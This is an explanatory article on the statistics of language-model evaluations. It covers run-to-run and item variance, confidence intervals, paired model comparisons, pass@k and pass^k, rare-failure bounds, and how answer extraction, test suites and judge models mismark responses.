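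The software tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories, but tasks from the same repository don't resemble each other much. Qiu found that the repository typically accounts for only 3.4% of the variance in results. Even so, taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave a result only as precise as about 26 random ones would.

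Clustered methods need a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu tested one that repeatedly resamples whole repositories from the evaluation. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time with eight repositories, 53% with two and never with one, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. To correct this, Qiu estimates the intraclass correlation from other models' earlier results and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage on SWE-bench back to 94% or 95%.

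Repeated runs also do not reduce the uncertainty from using few templates. Running a ten-template test a hundred times gives a precise score for those ten templates but little evidence of how the model would score on others.

### What lowering the temperature does to the variance

Miller objects to lowering the temperature to remove run-to-run variance because doing so changes what the score measures and can shift the variance into the component that repeated runs can't reduce.

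He returns to the model whose success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and supposes that each item is a true-or-false question with a one-token answer. At temperature 0, every success probability above 50% becomes 100%, and every one below 50% becomes 0%. W falls from 1/6 to 0, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is 1/4 at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature doesn't make a single run more precise. With 100 such items, many runs at the ordinary temperature would bring the standard error for generalized accuracy down to 2.9 points, but at temperature 0 it stays at 5.0 points however many runs the evaluator makes.

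In that example the average score stays at 50%. In Miller's other example, the success probabilities are spread evenly from one third to 1. Three quarters of them are above 50%, so the average score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature 0, and B rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The total variance of a single run falls slightly, from 0.22 to 0.19, but the average score is then 8 points above the model's success rate at its ordinary setting.

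These examples are simple, and a model's success probability does not round up or down so neatly when it writes a long response. But the average can still shift, as it did when DeepSWE-preview's scores fell 11 to 15 points at temperature 0.

For one-token answers, Miller recommends using the model's probabilities instead of averaging repeated runs. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 70%, the answer scores 0.7. This removes the run-to-run variance without changing the temperature, so one pass through the items is as good as unlimited runs. The provider must reveal the probabilities, and the method does not work when the model reasons before it answers, because the probability of the final token then depends on the reasoning the model wrote in that run.

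### Intervals for small evaluations

Correct standard errors can still produce bad intervals when an evaluation has few items. The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve. To test this approximation on small evaluations, Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items and known success rates, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed marks many times, also contained the true rate too rarely.

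The interval's failure is easiest to see when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 20 items correctly, the estimated variance is zero and the interval has no width, even though 20 correct answers can't establish that the model never fails. If it answers 19 correctly, the interval extends past 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single run of unrelated items. The Wilson interval contains every success rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that rate. The Bayesian interval is based on the assumption that all success rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely before any answers are marked. Updating that assumption with c correct and w incorrect answers gives a Beta(1 + c, 1 + w) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. The table compares the three methods.

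| Correct answers | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |

Both alternatives take a line or two of code, and with thousands of items all three methods give nearly the same answer.

Neither alternative should be applied to all the marks from repeated runs, because both assume independent marks. Zhou and colleagues' misleading pooled interval was a Wilson interval. For clustered items, Bowyer and colleagues use a larger Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. It was the only method they tested that gave correct coverage at every sample size. The same model suits repeated runs, with each item as a cluster and its runs as the members.

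With around 100 items, pooling is a much worse mistake than using the bell curve. In simulations based on their own data, Zhou and colleagues found that pooled 95% intervals contained the population value only 60% to 72% of the time, while bell-curve intervals computed from each problem's average contained it 93% to 95% of the time. The choice of interval matters more with 20 or 30 items, or with scores close to 0% or 100%.

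### How many runs evaluators use

Published evaluations tend to repeat small tests and run large ones once. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of models, lists its November 2026 settings in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It ran 40 physics problems from CritPt five times each and the 66 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times. It ran the 3,000 knowledge questions of AA-Omniscience and a multilingual test of about 6,000 questions only once. It used ten runs for AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems that it has since retired. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond.

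The table shows how much those choices would reduce the uncertainty if each test had Miller's even spread of difficulty. Real tests differ, so the figures show only the rough scale of the reduction.

| Test | Items | Runs | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 10 | 2.4 points | 5.8 points |
| CritPt, hard subset | 40 | 5 | 2.9 points | 5.4 points |
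| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 2.9 points | 4.6 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 16 | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 1 | 0.7 points | 0.9 points |

Sixteen runs of GPQA-Diamond produce about 3,000 responses, as does one run of AA-Omniscience, and the two measure benchmark accuracy about equally well. AA-Omniscience has more questions, so it measures generalized accuracy more than twice as precisely. Ten runs of AIME 2025 make the score on its 30 problems fairly stable, but that score is still a weak guide to performance on competition maths in general.

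Cost also affects the number of runs. Artificial Analysis runs its 91 office-work tasks only once, and each attempt can take up to 500 steps. The formula for the best number of runs gives fewer repeats when runs are expensive, but a single run of so few tasks still leaves a wide margin of error for both targets.

Readers should also check what a published error bar represents. Epoch AI's main charts show one standard error on either side of the score, a range that contains the true value about 68% of the time when the bell-curve approximation holds. A 95% interval would be almost twice as wide.

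## Comparing models and choosing which summary of the runs to report

People mostly use evaluation scores to compare models. The separate error bars on two models' scores are a poor guide to whether the models differ, because the models usually answer the same items and tend to score poorly on the same ones.

### Subtracting scores item by item

Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 items and model B solves 54 of the same 100. If an evaluator treats the scores as independent and adds their variances, the six-point gap has a standard error of 7.0 points and could easily be due to chance.

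A paired comparison subtracts B's mark from A's on each item and computes the standard error from the spread of those differences. An item that both models solve, or both fail, has a difference of 0. If the models disagree on only eight items, with A ahead on seven and B on one, the standard error of the gap is 2.8 points. If they disagree on 46, with A ahead on 26 and B on 20, it is 6.8 points, and pairing has hardly helped. The general formula for n items is:

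variance of the gap = (variance of A's marks + variance of B's marks − 2 × covariance) / n

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same items. If both models' marks have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the gap by a fraction equal to the correlation between the marks.

Miller gives an example in which the evaluator knows each model's exact success probability on every item. The probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so each model's variance is 1/12. The correlation between the two models' probabilities is 0.5, so their covariance is 1/24. Without pairing, the variances add up to 1/6. Miller says pairing reduces this by a third, to 1/9, but the formula gives 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, a reduction of one half. A result of 1/9 would be right if the correlation were one third.

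When marks are 1 or 0, only the items on which two models disagree show which is better. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. Kübler and colleagues build on a test based on this principle, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. They compared Llama-3.1 8B with a version that does some of its calculations at lower precision, using 25,282 questions. The original alone was right on 1,241 questions, and the altered version alone on 1,042. Accuracy fell by just 0.79 percentage points, but if the models were equally accurate, a split at least this favorable to the original would occur less than twice in 100,000 attempts. This probability is called the p-value. The drop is 4.2 standard errors when the two models' answers are paired by question, but would be only 1.8 without pairing.

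Pairing requires the scores for each item, and many publishers release only averages. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the standard error of a paired gap is usually close to that of one model's score. For two models that each solve about half of 500 tasks, that is 2.2 percentage points, so a gap under about 4.4 points could be chance. The standard error of the gap can be much smaller when the models are very similar.

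(Pairing does not remove the bias from a judge model that marks one model's answers more generously than the other's.)

### Why repetition helps comparisons more

The previous section showed that repeated runs often add little precision to an estimate of a single model's generalized accuracy, because most of the variance comes from differences between items. A paired comparison of two models removes much of that variance but leaves the run-to-run variance, which is independent between the models. Extra runs can therefore remove a larger share of the remaining variance.

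The table extends Miller's example to items scored 1 or 0 and keeps the correlation between success probabilities at 0.5. It shows the variance of the gap before dividing by the number of items.

| | One run per item | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Paired | 5/12 | 1/12 |

With one run, pairing cuts the variance by only a sixth. Pairing and unlimited runs together cut it by five sixths.

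Wang reports a similar pattern for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical models that solve about half the problems, a gap between two models must reach 11 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level without pairing or averaging. Either method alone lowers that to 8 points, and both together lower it to 2 to 4 points. Across the evaluations in the study, run-to-run variance usually made up more than half of the paired variance.

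Averaging several answers per task helps most when the models are nearly the same. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same version of a model. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from run-to-run variation. With one answer per task, the gap between the two models was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging the answers of five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

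### How many items and runs a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. For a paired comparison, Miller gives the number of items this requires:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + W_A / K_A + W_B / K_B) / δ²

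Here δ is the difference to detect, and D is the variance, across items, of the gap between the two models' success probabilities. W is each model's run-to-run variance, and K is its number of runs per item. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 sets the power. Because the formula divides by δ², detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many items.

The table applies the formula to a difference of 3 points, with Miller's values of 1/9 for D and 1/6 for each W.

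| Runs per item | Items needed | Responses from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,876 | 3,876 |
| 2 | 2,423 | 4,846 |
| 5 | 1,551 | 7,755 |
| 10 | 1,260 | 12,600 |
| Unlimited | 969 | Unlimited |

As with a single model, using one run per item requires the fewest total responses, but using ten requires only a third as many items. If the number of items is fixed, the same formula gives the smallest difference that the evaluation can reliably detect. Miller calculates that with 198 items, going from one run per item to ten lowers this difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

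Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of SWE-bench Verified are needed to compare two agents, using the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Detecting a 2-point difference in benchmark accuracy takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. For generalized accuracy, with Miller's value of D, differences smaller than about 4 points can't be detected reliably, even with unlimited runs of the 500 tasks.

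Evaluators can also adjust the plan based on early responses. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed budget between trying different tasks and repeating selected ones, then use the disagreements between repeats to set the width of the confidence interval. They tested 16 model configurations on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with 1,100 responses each. Their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The method works best when repeats mostly agree.

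Repeating the same prompt may also be a worse use of money than rewording it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to allocate a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between items accounted for 80% of the variance. The best plan was to add items until they ran out and then reword the prompt, which roughly halved the error. Each new wording provides another run and also averages out some of the effect of wording.

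### Reruns counted as new items

An evaluator with ten runs of each model cannot validly pool all the marks in McNemar's test as if every run had used new items. Kübler and colleagues show why with the case of reruns that all give the same marks.

Suppose two models disagree on 20 items, with A ahead on 12 and B on 8. A fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 20 tosses about 25% of the time, so the p-value is 0.25 and the evidence for A is weak. If the evaluator pools five runs with identical results, the counts become 60 and 40, and the p-value falls to 0.03. Ten such runs give 120 and 80, with a p-value of about 0.003. The evaluator has learned nothing new about how the models would do on other items, but can make the p-value as small as they like by adding runs.

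The valid method starts by averaging each model's runs on each item and subtracting one average from the other. If the models are equally good, their labels are interchangeable on any item, so a difference of +0.3 was as likely as −0.3. A program randomly keeps or flips the sign of each item's difference, recalculates the overall average, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled averages at least as large as the real one, with 1 added to both the number of such averages and the number of shuffles so that the p-value is never zero.

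Kübler and colleagues applied this test to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with 24 runs of each question from AIME 2025 and GPQA. A plain rerun of the whole evaluation scored 0.5 points higher than the original, with no evidence of a decline (p = 0.76). When they limited the model to 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000, its score fell by 7.0 points (p = 0.00001, the lowest possible with the 100,000 shuffles they used).

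Reruns count as new evidence about benchmark accuracy. If two models each repeat their own answers on every run and their scores differ, they certainly differ on those items.

### How often the better model wins

A model can be better on average and still lose a particular comparison. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, measured how often this happens by running 12 models and ten reasoning strategies 30 times on each of six tasks. A reasoning strategy is a procedure for using a model, such as having it explore several lines of argument and choose among them. According to the 2026 version of the paper, the best strategy outscored the runner-up in 77% of head-to-head runs on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several documents, and the best model outscored the runner-up in 88%.

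If scores follow a bell curve and both systems vary equally from run to run, a 77% win rate means their averages are only about one standard deviation apart. Averaging five runs of each system would put the better one ahead about 95% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an agent that is truly 1.5 points better would lose about one in four single-run comparisons.

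These reversals can happen even when no run goes well or badly as a whole. Potatmitis and colleagues found that differences between repeats of a whole run explained only about 1% of the variance in item scores. About a quarter of the variance remained after accounting for the task, system, item, repeat and number of tokens, and this remainder includes changes in an item's score from one run to the next. Many of those changes cancel out in an average, but the rest can reverse the order of two systems with close scores.

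### Reporting the best run

A developer who runs an evaluation several times can publish the highest score. In the ten runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 34.4% and scored 37.0% in its best run. Devstral-2 averaged 34.9% with the same scaffold. Publishing DeepSWE-preview's best run beside Devstral-2's average would wrongly show DeepSWE-preview ahead by 2.1 points.

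Choosing the best run turns random error into bias, and more runs make the bias larger. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of three runs is on average 1.3 points above the true mean, the best of ten is 2.3 points above, and the best of a hundred is 3.8 points above. If a developer compares the best of five runs of its own model with a single run of an equally good rival model, its own model will score higher five times in six.

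The same bias arises if the developer tries several prompts or scaffolds and publishes only the most successful, or keeps adding runs until the score looks good. The developer can avoid it by deciding the number of runs in advance and publishing the average of all of them. The developer also needs a rule for crashed runs, because discarding only the low-scoring ones introduces the same bias.

### The mean, pass@k and pass^k

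Publishing the average is the right choice when the reader wants to know how often one attempt will succeed. Some users can make several attempts and keep one that works, and others need every attempt to work. Two further measures cover these cases:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, averaged over the items.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed, averaged over the items.

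Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019 to evaluate programs that translate pseudocode into code. The usual way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for customer-service agents. If a model succeeds in c of m runs of an item, the estimates for that item are:

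pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m, and it is 0 if k is larger than m. With k = 1, both formulas give c/m, the ordinary success rate.

If a model solves an item in seven of ten runs, its mean score on that item is 0.7. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs. Only three runs failed, so every choice includes at least one success, and pass@5 is 1. All five runs succeeded in only 21 of the choices, so pass^5 is 21/252, or about 0.083.

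A simpler method raises the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 0.7⁵ = 0.168 for pass^5, but this estimate is too high on average. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving an item, so its true pass^2 is 0.25, and it is run twice. The observed rate is 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and its square averages 0.375. The formula with C gives 1 when both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.25. That formula is right on average over many items, but its estimate for a single item can be far off, so a pass@5 of 1 from ten runs does not mean that the model will always succeed within five attempts.

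The measures can distinguish models that have the same mean, such as the previous section's example of one model with a 60% chance of solving each item and another that always solves 60% of the items and never solves the rest.

| | Mean | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance on every item | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Always solves 60% of items | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The first model is better for someone who can check answers and try again, while the second is better for someone who needs consistent results and can find out in advance which tasks it handles.

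pass@k is useful only if something can recognise a correct answer among the k attempts. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result when an oracle that knows the tests picks the best attempt. Their best model solved 37.7% of HumanEval's problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. When they had to pick one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the program to which the model gave the highest average token probability, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from extra attempts therefore depended on having the tests. In a multiple-choice evaluation, where a user has no such check, pass@k is misleading: someone guessing among four options has a pass@5 of 76%.

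pass^k suits work in which customers bring the same request again and again. In the retail part of τ-bench, an agent handles returns and exchanges for a simulated customer. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts but had a pass^8 of only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 2%, so the model must have handled some tasks very reliably.

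Since pass@k rises with k and pass^k falls, scores for different values of k can't be compared directly. The best settings can also depend on k. One of the smaller models that Chen and colleagues tested did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100, because a more varied set of attempts is more likely to include a correct one.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the mean to get the chance that two more attempts will both succeed when the first has succeeded. This ratio is 36% for the first model in the table and 100% for the second. A model that always solves the same 5% of tasks and no others would also get 100%, so the ratio needs to appear beside the mean.

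### Rare failures

The mean success rate gives every failure the same weight, however serious. A mean of 99% may be excellent for an agent that answers questions about opening hours, but an agent that manages a company's files could have the same mean and delete the wrong folder once in every hundred tasks. A small number of runs will probably contain no serious failures.

If a failure has probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A failure with a probability of 1% has only about a 5% chance of appearing at least once in five runs. It takes about 300 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

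If an evaluator sees no failures in n runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(The first two rows use the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because 3/n is too high when n is small.)

These limits apply only to what the runs sampled, so 300 runs of one prompt without a failure are little evidence about other prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand makes a model fail half the time and the rest never cause a failure. An evaluator who runs 1,000 different prompts once each has a 39% chance of seeing a failure. Running 100 prompts ten times each lowers the chance to under 10%, because the smaller set probably doesn't include a prompt that can cause a failure.

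In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Their method estimates how likely each query is to produce a harmful response, even if no such response has appeared yet. It then measures how quickly the highest of these probabilities rise as the sample grows, and extrapolates to much larger numbers of queries.

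Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Each forecast depends on the ten riskiest queries in the sample, so a different sample can change it considerably. The method also assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries in real use as in the evaluation, and more runs cannot reveal a failure that only a new kind of query would trigger.

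## How automatic scorers misread responses

Every measure in the previous section, from the mean to pass^k, depends on correct marks. Automatic scorers make two kinds of error. A false fail is a correct response marked wrong, and a false pass is a wrong response marked correct. More runs do not average out the resulting bias, as discussed in the first section.

### Extracting the answer

A text-matching rule usually extracts the final answer from the response, often by searching for a phrase the prompt told the model to use, and then compares that answer with the answer key. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured the errors at each step for 36 open-weight models on 15 tests. Their prompt told the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by their answer.

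In one item, the model had to read a passage about psychology and say what "the ISA" was. The correct answer was "Identity Structure Analysis (ISA)". Llama-3 1B began its response "The ISA, or Identity Structure Analysis, is a methodology", but the scorer marked it wrong because the response never included "Final answer:" and the extraction rule therefore found no answer.

The share of responses from which the rule could not extract an answer varied widely between models, even on the same test. The table gives this share for four models on MMLU-Pro and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

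| Model | MMLU-Pro | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 6.0% | 92.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3 3B | 47.4% | 20.2% |

Larger models usually followed the answer format more often, but Llama-3 70B followed it much less often on MATH than smaller models in its family. Failed answer extraction alone lowered its MATH score by about 72 points, and its rank among the 36 models fell by 16 places.

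A response can also contain more than one answer. Suppose the prompt tells a model to put its answer between tags, and the model writes 17 in one pair, then corrects it to 19 in a second pair. A scorer that uses the first pair would grade 17 instead of 19. For this reason, Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, scored the last pair, or the whole response if it had no tags.

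Vasileva gave 15 models prompts with up to 12 instructions each, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. The scoring program relied on tags to separate a model's answer from its reasoning. When a model left the tags out, the program checked both, so a word limit meant for the answer also applied to the reasoning. Twelve of the models used the tags at least 90% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used them only 47% of the time. It came third for the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction, but eleventh for the share of individual instructions it followed. Vasileva attributes this mismatch to the missing tags.

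More elaborate rules try several patterns in turn. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, look first for an answer in a box, then for phrases such as "The answer is", then in blocks of code, and finally near the end of the response. They report a 98.7% success rate. Each fallback recovers some answers that the earlier patterns miss, but is more likely to pick up the wrong text. For example, if a model asked for the largest number in a list runs out of tokens while copying the list, a rule that takes the last number might pick the right one by luck. Srivastava and colleagues add checks for each task to avoid mistaking copied input for an answer.

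### Comparing it with the answer key

A scorer can extract the correct answer and still record a false fail. Falcon-3 7B solved a geometry problem whose answer was 45 and wrote "Final answer:" as instructed, but it wrapped the number in code that draws a box around it. The rule extracted the code along with the number, so the result did not match the plain "45" in the key.

Errors of this second kind distorted scores more than failed extraction did for many of the models that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested. On MMLU-Pro, the rule extracted an answer from about 96% of Qwen-3 32B's responses, but the model's score was still 38 points too low. Across the multiple-choice tests, Qwen-3 32B fell an average of 18 places in the ranking. Gemma-3 4B rose six places, although the rule hardly changed its score.

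For reading tests, the rule used ROUGE-L. The usual version finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, works out what fraction of each text it covers, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. A response passed if it scored at least 0.5. If the answer key is "Paris" and the model answers "in the city of Paris", the shared word covers all of the key but only a fifth of the response, so the correct answer scores 0.33 and fails. If the key is "north of the river" and the model answers "south of the river", the wrong answer scores 0.75 and passes.

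False passes can offset false fails and so hide them in the overall score. On GPQA, failed answer extraction lowered Llama-3 1B's score by 3.8 points, but comparison errors raised it by a net 5.8 points. The score was therefore only two points too high, even though the scoring rule mismarked at least 9.6% of the responses.

(The true marks in this study came from a large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5. Eleven people independently labelled 3,212 of the responses, and their labels matched the model's 97.5% of the time.)

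In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied false fails in Prime Verifier, a widely used program for marking maths. They collected 226,000 responses that had the right format but that the program had marked wrong, and had two language models mark them again. Both models accepted 87,000 of the responses, or 38.5%. Xu and colleagues then read 200 of the accepted responses themselves and found that 199 were correct.

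The full set had four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, so Prime Verifier's false fails were less than 9% of the total, not 38.5%. That is still enough to lower a score by more than eight points.

Xu and colleagues sorted the false fails into seven broad classes and 31 narrower ones. The most common broad class was differences in language, where the key or the response contains ordinary words. For example, the key might be "impossible" when the model writes "no solution". Formatting differences, such as missing spaces, came second, and notation differences, such as "x > 3" in place of the interval "(3, ∞)", came third. Programmers can add a rule for each case they think of, but with 31 narrower classes they will probably miss some.

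A scorer can reject every correct answer a model gives to a problem, even over repeated attempts. In a training experiment by Xu and colleagues, a model attempted each problem eight times. Early in training, the scoring program Prime Verifier found no correct attempt on 50% of the problems, while a language model used as a scorer found none on 35%. On the other 15%, Prime Verifier rejected every correct attempt, probably because a model tends to write its answer to a given problem in much the same way each time. Xu and colleagues had also chosen problems that models seldom passed, which favors problems whose answers the scorer misreads.

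### Fixing the format or replacing the rule

An evaluator can require a stricter answer format, but this can change how well the model performs. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to reply with only the final answer, the average score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 73.6% to 43.1%, because the models could not reason first. Letting them reason and then asking for a formatted last line restored the maths score. But on CoQA, a reading test, models scored 76.5% even with this milder requirement, compared with 86.7% when they could answer in any form.

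The alternative is a scorer that can handle varied wording. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT-as-a-Judge, on about a million labelled responses to decide whether a response agrees with the answer key. The table shows how often BERT-as-a-Judge, the text-matching rule and an ordinary language model used as a judge each matched the true marks.

| Test | Text-matching rule | Qwen-3 14B as judge | BERT-as-a-Judge |
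|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 88.7% | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD-v2 (reading) | 72.3% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
| MATH | 73.3% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 91.6% | 93.5% | 92.5% |

The rule looks accurate on AIME 2025 only because the problems were too hard for these models. The models solved about 14% of them, so a scorer that marked every response wrong would have been right about 86% of the time. BERT-as-a-Judge may have an unfair advantage, since Nemotron produced both its training labels and the marks in this comparison, and it could have learned some of Nemotron's mistakes.

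Using BERT-as-a-Judge only when the rule extracts no answer might save money, but on multiple-choice tests this raised accuracy from 88.8% to just 90.5%. Using it for every response gave 97.7%. Most of the errors were in answers that the rule had extracted and then misjudged, so BERT-as-a-Judge never checked them.

### What to do with unreadable responses

When a scorer cannot extract an answer from a response, the evaluator has to decide how to count that response. For example, a scorer might mark 60 of 100 responses correct and 30 wrong, and fail to extract an answer from the other 10.

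| Policy | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count unreadable responses as wrong | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Drop them | 60 / 90 | 66.7% |
| Have people read them, and find 7 correct | 67 / 100 | 67% |

The score has to be between 60% and 70%, whatever the ten responses contain. Counting them all as wrong gives the lowest possible score, 60%. Dropping them amounts to assuming that they are correct as often as the readable ones, which is nearly true here. If reviewers had found only one correct answer among the ten, the score would be 61%, and dropping them would have overstated it by almost six points.

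Dropping unreadable responses is especially risky when models break the answer format more often on harder problems. The rule that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested failed to extract an answer from 0.6% of Qwen-3 32B's responses to GSM8K and 50% of its responses to AIME 2024, a far harder test. They capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut some off before the last line. If an evaluator pooled the two tests and dropped the unreadable responses, the average would give too much weight to the easier problems.

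When a scorer can't read many of a model's responses, neither counting them as wrong nor dropping them gives a reliable score. The scorer could read only two of Ministral-3 14B's answers to the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Counting the other 28 as wrong made the model's score 50 points too low, and dropping them would have left a score based on two problems.

The right policy also depends on why there is no readable answer. If the service was down, the evaluator can run the item again. Refusals are harder to classify, and Vasileva's study treats two kinds differently. The provider's safety filter blocked 340 of Claude 4.7 Opus's 4,527 responses, and another 57 requests failed because of temporary errors. Vasileva dropped all of these. The model followed every instruction in 49.6% of the remaining cases. Counting the missing responses as failures would lower that figure to about 45%.

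The scored responses included refusals that a model wrote itself. GPT-5.2 failed the instruction to avoid a certain letter 493 times, and in 443 of those cases it used the letter while explaining that the task was not feasible. Including and excluding such refusals are both defensible, but the choice affects some models much more than others. Readers can judge the effect only if the evaluator publishes the number of missing and unreadable responses for each model, with the reasons.

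### Test suites that demand too much or too little

A test suite does not have to interpret any prose, so its errors come mostly from what its author expected the code to do.

A test is too strict if it requires something that the task did not ask for. Suppose a task asks for a function that lists customers with unpaid bills, and the test expects the list "Ali, Bea". A program that returns "Bea, Ali" does what the task asked but fails, because the test requires alphabetical order. A model that usually lists customers in the order of their bills, which here puts Bea first, will fail on most runs.

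A test is too lax if a faulty program can pass it. Suppose the task is to decide whether a year is a leap year, and the suite tries only 2023 and 2024. A program that says yes to every year divisible by four passes both tests, although it is wrong about 1900. (The section on human review describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks.)

Tests that work well separately can also conflict when combined. Vasileva wrote a checking program for each of 36 types of instruction. One type asks for a numbered list, and another asks for a certain number of integers. The program that counts integers would also count the list's own "1." and "2.", so a response that followed both instructions could fail. Vasileva's software screens out such combinations before it sends any prompts.

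Vasileva also looked for false passes, using 444 prompts that no response could satisfy. One kind of prompt forbids the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". Any response that passed every check would have shown that at least one check was faulty, but none of the 15 models' responses did. This method can reveal a check that ignores a clear violation, but not a test suite like the leap-year one, which omits the difficult case. To find such gaps, an evaluator can plant known mistakes in a correct program and see whether the tests detect them. To find tests that are too strict, the evaluator can run the suite on several correct programs by different people, since a failure then points to a fault in the tests.

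### Judge models and long records

A judge model can accept an answer in any wording, so format causes fewer errors. Its errors are more often about substance, especially when the response is long and the marking guidance has many parts.

Evaluators often divide the guidance into a rubric, a list of criteria that a response should meet. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 cases, each pairing one criterion with one agent output. About two thirds of the outputs were research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and the rest were complete records of coding work, averaging 49,400 tokens. Human annotators had decided whether each output met its criterion.

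In the coding cases, the output met the criterion 83% of the time, so a judge that always said yes would have been right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge labels correctly and the share of unmet ones. A judge that always says yes gets 50%. (When a judge's verdict was unreadable, they replaced it with a random one, which is right half the time on average.)

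| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges were about as accurate as the human annotators. The comparison slightly favors the annotators, because the final labels came from settling their disagreements. Both may be less accurate in ordinary use, since Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

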